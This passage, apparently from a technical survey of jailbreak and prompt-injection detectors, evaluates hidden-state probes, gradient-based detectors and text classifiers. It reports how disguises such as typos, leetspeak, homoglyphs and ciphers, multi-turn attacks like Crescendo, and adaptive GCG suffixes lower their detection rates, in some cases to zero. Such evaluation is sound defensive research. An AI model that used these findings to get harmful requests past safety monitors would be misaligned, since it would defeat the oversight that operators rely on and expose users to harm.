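| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on misspelt text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
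| Trained and read after the suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

The suffix probe missed 1.3% of the misspelt malicious messages, compared with 6.2% for the probe trained on misspelt text. It also did better on clean text, so part of its advantage comes from a better reading position overall. The improvement depends on where the suffix is placed in the chat format as well as on distance. David and colleagues put the suffix in a system block, which is separate from the user's message. When they put the same text inside the user's message, about twice as much rotation remained at the end.

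The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds and 3.75 MB of memory to a single request. For a batch of 32 requests, it added 71 milliseconds to the 201 milliseconds needed to process short prompts, and 135 milliseconds to the 4,152 milliseconds needed for the longest ones. The relative delay is therefore largest when a server handles many short prompts at once.

Training on misspelt text requires the developer to guess which errors users will make. It also depends on harmful and harmless hidden states remaining separable after the errors. Some evidence suggests that separability declines, though it comes from probes for truth rather than harm. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes on statements altered with typos, punctuation noise, translation or unusual word order, and tested them on statements altered in the same way. The probes still became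 worse at separating true statements from false ones as the text became less like ordinary writing.

The suffix has been tested more narrowly than the pooled probes. David and colleagues report its results only for the bundle, where the edits are mostly near the end and added distance should help most. Typos throughout the message would alter much of the text that the suffix draws on, so the remaining loss could be larger. On seven datasets left out of training, the suffix raised the TPR on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%, but the loss from typos was 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it.

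All the probe tests used one layer of one model, and the repair used one suffix. The rotations occurred in all three models, but probes on the other two might lose a different amount, and the repair might not work as well. David and colleagues also fixed the edits in advance, so the loss of 0.6 points was measured on ordinary typing errors. They report no figure for an attacker who knows about the suffix and adapts to it.

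### Deliberate disguise

People can disguise a request by replacing letters with similar-looking digits (*leetspeak*), using lookalike letters from other alphabets (*homoglyphs*) or inserting invisible characters. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on 405 prompt injections disguised in these ways. All seven are text-only classifiers, so their results provide a comparison for hidden-state and gradient-based detectors but don't show how well those detectors withstand the same disguises.

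| Text-only detector | Type | Disguised attacks flagged | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Weighted counts of words and word pairs | 97% | 41% |
| DistilBERT | Small language model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data | 99% | 47% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Larger language model fine-tuned on the same data | 99% | 38% |
| ProtectAI | Ready-made prompt-injection classifier | 91% | 22% |
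| DeBERTa-PI | Ready-made prompt-injection classifier | 97% | 80% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Ready-made malicious-prompt classifier | 32% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Ready-made general safety classifier | 48% | 18% |

The last column shows false alarms on harmless prompts that Shire and Kim selected or wrote to resemble attacks, so it overstates the rate expected in ordinary traffic. Even so, DeBERTa-PI's 97% detection rate means little if it also flags 80% of these prompts. The first three detectors had trained on the kinds of disguise used in the test, so their scores don't show how they would handle a new kind.

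PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the benchmark's main test set, so their low scores are mostly not due to disguise. Three of the four ready-made detectors caught a larger share of the disguised attacks than of those in the main test set.

The 405 prompts include no harmless text with the same disguises, so a detector that flags any odd character could score well without recognizing an attack. The attacks were also static. Shire and Kim counted an attack as successful if the detector did not flag it, and did not check whether a model could understand the disguised text or would act on it.

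Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, disguised both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They too tested only text classifiers. LightGBM, a decision-tree method trained on counts of words and short character sequences, caught 94% of the disguised jailbreaks. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters caught 56%. A fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 model caught 86%, but its published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about three quarters of the disguised harmless prompts. On undisguised text, both fine-tuned models caught at least 95% of the jailbreaks, with few false alarms.

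LightGBM's advantage may come from some short character sequences that survive when other letters in the word change. The same changes give a fine-tuned language model a different series of tokens. However, Majhi and colleagues found that the count-based classifiers missed most jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources, so these classifiers may depend heavily on familiar fragments.

A filter can also detect the disguise itself. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. One 613-character English passage had 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher replaced each letter with another, it had 294 tokens, or 2.1 per token. Thresholds between 2.7 and 2.9 separated ordinary prompts from five kinds of encoded text with at least 99% accuracy on four tokenizers. This text-only filter detects encoding rather than harm, so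 it would also flag a harmless message in the same cipher. A few typos in a long message would barely change the average.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states still indicate harm under a deliberate cipher. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) developed probes for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They considered an attacker who can fine-tune the model to understand a new character-level cipher. Probes from the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining. The abstract gives an AUROC of over 98.85%, but the introduction gives "up to 98.85%", so some of the results may be lower.

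The fine-tuning matters because a cipher also hides a request from the model unless the model can decode it. A model that can decode the request must represent enough of its content to answer, and in these tests existing probes could use that representation. The probes combined evidence from many tokens, so the result does not show that a last-token probe would do as well. AUROC also does not show how many harmful exchanges the probes would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

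None of these experiments included a gradient-based detector. The closest result comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that Vicuna-7B with Gradient Cuff refused every encoded request. Those requests used a fixed encoding, so the result can't be used to estimate how a few typos would affect Gradient Cuff. GradSafe computes its gradient from the prompt's tokens, so a typo will usually change its score, but the size of that change hasn't been measured.

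## Unfamiliar data, long conversations and different models

A detector in use receives prompts from sources its developers never sampled, and some of these prompts are long documents or conversations with many turns. On such data, its scores may separate harmful inputs from harmless ones less well, or they may separate them equally well but all shift higher or lower, so the old threshold no longer fits. Moving the detector to another model adds a further risk, because the signal it depends on may be weak or missing there. Choosing a new threshold helps with shifted scores, but not with poorer separation or a weak or missing signal.

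### How a random split can mislead

Developers usually pool several datasets, shuffle the prompts, train on one part and test on the rest, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 role-play jailbreaks from a single collection. A probe that detects only the layout of an email would get a perfect test score, but it would miss an attack formatted as an email and flag a harmless request from someone writing a play.

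Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined how serious this problem is for probes, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts, 47% of the total, include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Fomin merged two datasets for testing, leaving 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe can therefore label prompts from those 11 datasets correctly just by recognising their source. A linear classifier trained to name a prompt's source from Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer hidden states was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

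### Leaving one dataset out

*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes this advantage. Given datasets D₁ … D_K, the evaluator trains a detector on all of them except D_i, tests it on D_i, and repeats this for every i. Fomin compared the result with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The probes were linear and used one token's hidden state:

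| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The datasets' official test sets also failed to reveal the weaker performance on unfamiliar data. The AUROC on Llama was 0.997 because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

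The last column combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the combined AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own test set well, so part of the drop may come from mismatched scales. But ranking also suffered on some datasets. When the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt are scored separately, AUROC ranges from 0.655 to 0.994.

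Results at a single threshold varied just as widely. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench when trained without AdvBench, but only 43% of HarmBench when trained without HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of ordinary instructions and 17% of a set of office emails. When Fomin left both collections of harmful requests out of training, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, so training on one had been helping with the other. Using the last token of the chat template instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but cut it from 71% to 29% on a set of injections sent by email.

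Fomin also compared the probe with Llama Guard 3, with both set to a false positive rate of 3%. The probe caught 64% of the harmful requests, and Llama Guard caught 97%. For injections hidden in material such as emails, the probe caught 60% and Llama Guard caught 27%. The comparison on harmful requests favours Llama Guard, because it was trained to detect plain requests of this kind, while the probe was not trained on the dataset used to test it.

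Other studies also found that performance fell on unseen data, though not always by as much. David and colleagues ran the same procedure on their 29 datasets. The best probe's average AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, and accuracy depended much more on which dataset they left out than on the type of probe. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that F1 fell by 4 to 8 points when a detector that follows hidden states through the layers was trained on one dataset and tested on others.

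The evidence is mixed on whether the whole gap arises because probes recognize datasets. Fomin removed from the hidden states the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. If those directions served only as a shortcut, accuracy on unseen datasets should have improved. Instead, it fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one set of injections to a loss of 34 points on another. Some of the directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry information about harm as well.

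None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Even a probe that used no shortcuts would probably do worse on an unseen dataset, since that dataset may contain a kind of attack that the other datasets lack.

The evidence about format is clearer for text-only detectors. Shire and Kim changed only the format of some prompts, for instance by placing them inside JSON, a common data format. The main effect was more false alarms on harmless prompts, which suggests that the detectors had learned to associate certain formats with attacks.

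### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A developer can change the hidden state the probe uses instead of changing the probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a 29-token suffix after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. The probe scores the hidden state at the end of this suffix. The server then deletes the suffix, as in the repair for typing errors.

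They tested this on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and always left the tested benchmark out of training. To calculate AUROC, they compared each benchmark's malicious prompts with the same pool of harmless ones. One version of the suffix names the classes "malicious" and "benign", while another calls them "A" and "B" without saying what the letters mean. A neutral suffix asks the model to read the message carefully but not to classify it. The table gives the change from using no suffix, in percentage points:

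| Suffix | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | AUROC | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A or B | AUROC | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Malicious or benign | AUROC | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Neutral | TPR at 1% FPR | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| A or B | TPR at 1% FPR | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Malicious or benign | TPR at 1% FPR | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the meaningful ones, so most of the improvement in ranking seems to come from the request to classify, whatever the classes are called. But the request alone is not always enough, because asking Llama to classify messages by length lowered AUROC by 1.6 points.

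The labels made much more difference at a strict threshold. On Llama, average TPR at 1% FPR was 31% with no suffix, 22% with the labels "A" and "B", and 51% with "malicious" and "benign". On HarmBench, the "A" and "B" suffix raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90 but lowered TPR at 1% FPR from 24% to 4.5%, so an operator who chose a suffix by AUROC could easily pick one that does worse at a strict threshold. TPR at 1% FPR is a noisy measure, but on Llama and Gemma it was higher with "malicious" and "benign" than with "A" and "B" on all nine benchmarks.

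The gains on Qwen were small, partly because its probe already had an AUROC of about 0.94. Suffixes also helped in 110 of 120 comparisons using probes that pool many tokens, although the best wording varied by probe type. All these tests used single messages, so they don't show whether a suffix would help in a long conversation.

### GradSafe in conversations

A user can spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message states it fully. To apply GradSafe to conversations, Sheta and colleagues join the last W user turns into one text, score it, and repeat this after every turn. If h₁ … h_m are the user's turns and S is GradSafe's score, the conversation's score is

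S_W = max S(h_{t−W+1} … h_t), over t = 1 … m.

With four turns and W = 3, the detector scores turn 1, turns 1–2, turns 1–3 and turns 2–4, and keeps the highest score. It ignores the model's answers because it is meant to act before the model writes one.

In their main tests, Sheta and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and compared 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks with two sets of harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first set, which had 183 conversations on topics such as cooking and travel. The second set had 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen to have about as many turns as the jailbreaks.

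With three-turn windows, AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. The same threshold wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the real ones. Scoring the whole history as one text gave similar results, with AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.74 and the false positive rate rising from 15.3% to 90.7%.

Several things besides realism contribute to this contrast. Most of the synthetic conversations have only two turns, and longer conversations have more windows and so more chances of a high score. The threshold was the one with the best F1 on a test set in which three quarters of the conversations were attacks, which favours catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. A manual check found jailbreak templates in some of the WildChat conversations, so some of the alarms counted as false were correct. Sheta and colleagues don't say how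 many, but such conversations would have to be extremely common to account for a rate of 90.9%.

Against the real conversations, scoring each turn separately worked best:

| User turns scored together | AUROC | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.787 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.761 | 40% |
| All | 0.738 | 32% |

Single turns also gave the highest AUROC for each of the six attack tactics that had enough examples to compare. In conversations with at least seven user turns, AUROC was 0.862 for single turns and 0.741 for the whole history.

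Results were much worse on Crescendo, an automated attack in which a second language model works towards a harmful goal over several turns. Sheta and colleagues ran it on 200 goals from HarmBench and kept the 149 conversations that produced harmful answers. The other 51 runs stopped because of a technical limit. AUROC was 0.502 for single turns, no better than chance, and 0.305 for three-turn windows, so successful attacks usually scored lower than harmless conversations. Reversing the score would not help, because the detector would then rank the human-written jailbreaks below harmless conversations.

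GradSafe's near-chance performance on Qwen2.5-7B, noted earlier, was on the human-written jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.561 for single turns and 0.591 for the whole history, whereas on Llama it was higher for single turns.

None of these attacks was adaptive, so GradSafe failed on Crescendo and Qwen without anyone trying to evade it.

### Do added turns dilute the signal?

Sheta and colleagues attribute the advantage of short windows to dilution, in which harmless turns add gradients that don't match the unsafe reference and pull the combined gradient away from it. This would explain why AUROC on Llama falls steadily as windows grow from one turn to seven, and why short windows do well in long conversations.

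However, the experiments do not test the explanation directly. A direct test would add harmless turns to a fixed harmful one and track how the score changes. AUROC alone can't show whether longer windows lower the scores of attacks or raise those of harmless conversations. Also, the gradient for several joined turns is not the average of the turns' own gradients, because GradSafe computes a single loss, for the reply "Sure", after the whole text.

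Sheta and colleagues tried three ways of subtracting or dividing out the effect of earlier context. This should have helped if the only problem were an unwanted harmless component, but AUROC fell from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717, which counts against that simple version of the theory. The researchers suggest that the correction removed useful signal along with the harmless context. A new reference built from multi-turn attacks didn't help either, although that test had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

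A likely reason single-turn scoring fails on Crescendo is that the user's messages contain little explicit harm. Most of the harmful content is in the model's answers, which the detector doesn't use. Llama Guard 3 did even worse when restricted to the same user turns, with an AUROC of 0.139 on single turns. Dilution cannot explain the single-turn failure, because a single turn contains no other turns to dilute it, but it may account for some of GradSafe's further fall, from 0.502 to 0.305, as the windows grow.

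The results on Qwen do not fit the dilution explanation, but they are weak evidence against it because all the scores were near chance. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) provides better evidence that context can help, from a different kind of detector. This detector uses a separate text encoder and compares each input with typical harmful and harmless examples. It was more accurate with the accumulated user history than with the current turn alone. The attacks in that test spread their instructions over several turns, so only the history contained the whole request. The detector had also learned from complete prompts, whereas GradSafe's reference comes from short single prompts. Dilution therefore plausibly explains the results for human-written attacks on Llama, but it is not a general reason to ignore earlier turns.

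### Long inputs and known jailbreaks on Gemini

When a probe averages its scores over all tokens, harmless tokens dilute the scores of harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues measured how much this matters in their study of probes for cyber misuse. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single prompts, with only 41 multi-turn attacks. The harmless long inputs in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens of code. The long attacks placed a harmful request before the code, after it or near its end. Another test applied published jailbreak methods, none of which appeared in the training data, to short harmful requests.

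| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless inputs flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
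| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Best ten-token average, with attention weights | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% |

Kramár and colleagues trained the two linear probes the same way, so the differences between them come mainly from pooling and the choice of threshold. The probe that used the mean missed almost every long attack. The one that used a moving average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, which were about security and written to resemble attacks.

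Training on long inputs solved most of the attention probe's problem with them, cutting missed attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. The best ten-token average came close to this without any long training examples. For long inputs, a suitable pooling rule can therefore replace most of the expensive training data. (The attention probe's false alarms on long inputs, mentioned earlier, do not appear at this threshold. The version trained on short inputs had the opposite problem, with no false alarms and many missed attacks.)

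The choice of architecture helped less with conversations. Every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, except the moving average, which raised many false alarms. The training data had so few multi-turn examples that adding more might help, but the study did not test this. Judging from the published percentages, the multi-turn false alarm rates were measured on only about 61 harmless conversations, so small differences between them mean little.

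Known jailbreaks were easier to detect, and the attention, MultiMax and ten-token probes missed only 2% to 5% of them. The mean probe's 70.5% may overstate the weakness of linear probes, because Kramár and colleagues tuned the training settings for larger probes. In a separate comparison on other tasks, their linear probe did clearly worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work.

### What a new threshold can repair

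*Recalibration* means choosing a new threshold, usually from recent data, without changing the scores. This moves the detector to a different point on the same ROC curve, so AUROC stays the same. Recalibration can correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but it can't make the scores better at separating harmful inputs from harmless ones.

On three-turn conversations, GradSafe flagged 90.9% of real harmless conversations when its threshold was chosen on synthetic data. Recalibrating the threshold on those real conversations can reduce that to 10%, but the detector then catches only 40% of the attacks. Catching more attacks without adding false alarms would require scores that better separate attacks from harmless conversations.

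Kramár and colleagues' results show the same trade-off for a probe. In an earlier analysis they had given missed attacks one fifth of the weight when choosing thresholds. For the ten-token probe, this version flagged 1.6% of the harmless multi-turn conversations instead of 11.5%, but it missed 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%, and 7.7% of known jailbreaks instead of 2.4%. (The change in weights may also have led them to select a different training run, so the threshold may not account for all of the difference.)

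A single threshold may not suit every source. Fomin found that the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some unseen datasets to 0.73 on another. A service that can tell emails from chat messages could set a threshold for each, and Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on a conversation's length. A service that can't tell its sources apart has to use one threshold for all of them, and leave-one-dataset-out testing can check how well that threshold works. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that fixed one threshold at a low false positive rate and tested it on unseen datasets.

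A gain from recalibration can also be misleading. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the probe's F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables. But 95% of the prompts in BIPIA are malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.98. With an AUROC of 0.655, the probe was still poor at telling malicious prompts from benign ones.

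Formal methods for setting a threshold have the same limit. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets one that guarantees a minimum detection rate for multi-turn attacks. Given n calibration attacks and a target rate γ, the threshold must stop at least γ(n + 1) of them before the user sees any harmful content. With 99 attacks and a target of 90%, that means 90 attacks. A new attack then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time, if it is exchangeable with the calibration attacks. A threshold set on human-written jailbreaks would have no such guarantee for Crescendo. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a system that stopped every conversation at the start would satisfy it.

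Recalibration helps least when a detector's signal does not carry over to another model. With its threshold from Llama, GradSafe flagged between 39% and 83% of harmless conversations on Qwen, depending on the window. A new threshold can lower that rate to 10%, but GradSafe then catches only 10% to 15% of the attacks, little more than random flagging would. Sheta and colleagues had already rebuilt GradSafe's unsafe reference for Qwen, so an operator would need a different signal or a different detector.

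A probe can miss attacks on a new model because its threshold is too high, even if it still scores attacks above harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. InjecAgent contains only attacks, hidden in the output of software tools, so the result doesn't show whether the Qwen probe scored them no higher than harmless text, or well above it but still below 0.5. Testing this would require scoring harmless tool output with the same probe. If the attacks score clearly higher, a lower threshold is enough. If they don't, the probe needs different training data, or hidden states from another layer or token.

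## Adversarial suffixes and attacks designed against the detector

Automated searches often produce suffixes that look like gibberish, which are easy to catch if the attacker has not tried to hide them. Hu and colleagues tested a filter that measures only *perplexity*, the exponential of a text's average loss per token, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. With this filter, at a false positive rate of 5% to 6%, Llama-2 7B and Vicuna-7B refused every prompt from GCG, a widely used suffix search. Vicuna with the same filter refused only 1.4% of AutoDAN's prompts, which are readable. A high detection rate on static suffixes is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to harm.

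### Suffixes prepared without regard to the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested five internal detectors on static GCG suffixes, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 5% on ordinary prompts. They also measured the false positive rate on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Then they added such prompts, labelled harmless, to each detector's training data and repeated the test.

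| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged | Attacks flagged, with added data | OR-Bench prompts flagged, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |

The added data reduced false alarms on OR-Bench for every detector, but every detector also caught fewer attacks. SaP's detection rate fell the most, from 73% to 41%.

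HSF may have done poorly partly because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran it on the last token only, whereas Qian and colleagues used seven tokens for their main Llama-2 results. The OR-Bench figures are probably too low for all five detectors, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues left out harmless prompts that the model itself refused. They argued that no detector based on the model's internal signals could let such prompts through. The omission matters less to users, because the model would have refused those prompts anyway.

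HiddenDetect caught 83% of GCG attacks at an FPR of 5%, but stricter thresholds reduced this to 52% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. The last figure is rough because the test used 500 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm already gives an FPR of 0.2%. Still, Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their classifiers at an FPR of 0.1%, so an operator with similar requirements would learn little from the 83% figure.

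The results also depend on the model. These are the AUROCs for static GCG attacks on four models:

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 0.570 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.786 | 0.610 | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| SaP | 0.653 | 0.627 | 0.853 | 0.584 |
| GradSafe | 0.904 | 0.608 | 0.876 | 0.601 |
| HSF | 0.702 | 0.651 | 0.738 | 0.591 |

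Gradient Cuff's AUROC of 0.570 on Llama-2 is hard to reconcile with its 90% TPR in the first table. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 5% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, on the same prompts. The AUROC test used a different set of harmless prompts, which included real users' prompts from ToxicChat, but Gradient Cuff would have to flag more than a third of that set to bring the AUROC down to 0.570. The scoring may also explain the gap, because AUROC needs a single score and Gradient Cuff decides in two stages. If the researchers ranked prompts by the size of the gradient alone, the AUROC would not reflect the attacks that the first stage rejects.

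Some static attacks defeat detectors they weren't designed to defeat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that combines hand-written templates with a suffix found by search. GradSafe's AUROC against it was 0.886 on Llama-2 but 0.065 on Llama-3, 0.043 on Mistral and 0.012 on Vicuna. HSF's AUROC was 0.976 on Vicuna but 0.002 on Llama-3. AUROCs this close to 0 mean that the scores still separate attacks from harmless prompts, but in the wrong direction, with nearly every attack scoring lower than nearly every harmless prompt.

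### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

Static tests leave out attackers who know about the detector and work around it. An evaluator needs a *threat model* to specify which attackers a detector should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a prompt detector, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget.

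The attacker wants to obtain harmful help without being flagged. Research on images usually limits how far the attacker may alter a picture, so that a person would still see the same thing. This limit makes less sense for harmful requests. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware, which may look quite different after it is altered as long as it still does its damage.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep some values secret, such as an encryption key, if they are easy to replace and an attacker can't work them out by querying the system. A probe's weights are easy to replace, because retraining a probe takes little compute. But an attacker may be able to work them out if the service shows users a score, or even just which prompts it blocks.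 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends a threat model in which the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

An attacker's access ranges from seeing only the model's answers to having the weights of both the model and the detector. Testing against full access is a useful stress test, because a detector that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand one with less. Someone who has an open model's weights can simply run it without the detector, but full access is still a realistic assumption for some prompt injections. The attacker may know which open model another person's application uses and can prepare an attack on a private copy, but the attack still has to get past the application's detector.

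An attack budget can limit computation or the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues point out that limits on computation are unreliable, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. Attempts on a live service are easier to limit, since the operator can close an account after repeated flags, though an attacker who can practice on a private copy needs fewer attempts.

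### Adaptive attacks on four detectors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model and the detector. They adapted the GCG suffix attack separately to HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF and GradSafe, and tested each detector on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. ASR here is the share of attacks that worked on the model, whether or not the detector flagged them. The results for Llama-2 7B were:

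| Detector | TPR, static suffixes | TPR, adaptive suffixes | FPR in the adaptive test | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 9% | 81% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 6% | 62% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 4% | 67% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 3% | 57% |

HSF kept the highest TPR, but it had started with the lowest. On Vicuna-7B, the TPR of all four detectors was 0.00, and between 81% and 92% of the attacks worked. The detectors still flagged 4% to 8% of harmless prompts on that model, so flagging prompts at random at the same rate would have caught more attacks.

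The collapse on Vicuna is more informative for HiddenDetect than for GradSafe. GradSafe's AUROC there was only 0.601 on static suffixes, and a detector that weak is easy to defeat. HiddenDetect caught none of the adaptive attacks despite an AUROC of 0.954 on the static ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, MTK, but that matters less here than in an ordinary comparison, because a working attack shows that the detector can fail, whoever runs the attack. The main exception is when the researchers set up the detector badly, which is a reasonable worry about HSF with its single token.

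A more serious limitation is that both models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. Outsiders also don't have the weights of the leading closed models, so they could not run this kind of attack on one directly. The tests show that an attacker with full knowledge can defeat these four detectors on these two models, but they don't measure how much effort the same result would take on a large model behind a company's interface.

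None of the four detectors is an ordinary linear probe trained on many labelled examples. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that attacks often cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. It also reports that evading detection made the model worse at a complex coding task.

### Counting success and evasion together

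An adaptive test has to check whether the same prompt both evades the detector and gets useful help from the model with a harmful request. A low TPR alone isn't enough evidence, because a search may alter a harmful request until the detector no longer flags it but the model no longer gives useful help either. ASR alone also counts attacks that work on the model but that the detector would have stopped.

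For attack i out of n, let a_i be 1 if the model gives harmful help and 0 if it doesn't, and let d_i be 1 if the detector flags the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The joint evasion rate is

J = (1/n) Σ a_i (1 − d_i).

This needs nothing beyond the two results for each prompt. The product that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use instead, ASR × (1 − TPR), assumes that success and detection are independent. Without that assumption, the averages fix only a range:

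max(0, ASR − TPR) ≤ J ≤ min(ASR, 1 − TPR).

For GradSafe on Llama-2, 57 of every 100 attacks worked, and the detector flagged 12 of the 100. Between 45 and 57 successful attacks therefore went unflagged, depending on how many of the flags fell on attacks that worked. Multiplying the success rate by the unflagged rate (0.57 × 0.88) gives an estimate of 50, which assumes the detector flagged successful and failed attacks at the same rate.

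| Detector, Llama-2 7B | Published product | Possible joint evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| SaP | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| HSF | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.67 |
| GradSafe | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.57 |

The assumption hardly matters for HiddenDetect and doesn't matter at all when the TPR is zero, as with SaP and all four detectors on Vicuna. It matters most for HSF, where the rate could be anywhere from about two fifths to two thirds.

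The true figures may be higher than the product. Many internal detectors rely on signals related to refusal, so a prompt that weakens the model's tendency to refuse may also lower the detector's score. The effect can be large, as it was for Karne's indirect requests. Gemma gave harmful help for 53% of them and the linear probe missed 57%, so multiplying gives a joint rate of about 30%. The true rate was 40% to 42%, because the hidden-state detectors caught few of the requests that Gemma answered. Those requests were not adaptive attacks, and the gap may differ for suffixes.

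Another reason to treat the published rates as underestimates is that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose the attack setting with the highest ASR for each detector, regardless of how many of the successful attacks the detector flagged. A different setting may have the highest joint rate. For MTK, they reported a joint rate of 0.17, but another version of the attack reached 0.19. On Vicuna, the joint rates are already 0.81 to 0.92, so they could not rise much. On Llama-2, HSF and GradSafe could plausibly have done worse if the same attacks had been tuned for the joint rate.

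### Mixed results for Gradient Cuff

Gradient Cuff caught the most static suffixes in the first table, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not include it among the four detectors they attacked adaptively. Its own developers did. Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to it: GCG, PAIR and TAP, which like PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The table gives the share of attacks that the model and detector together refused:

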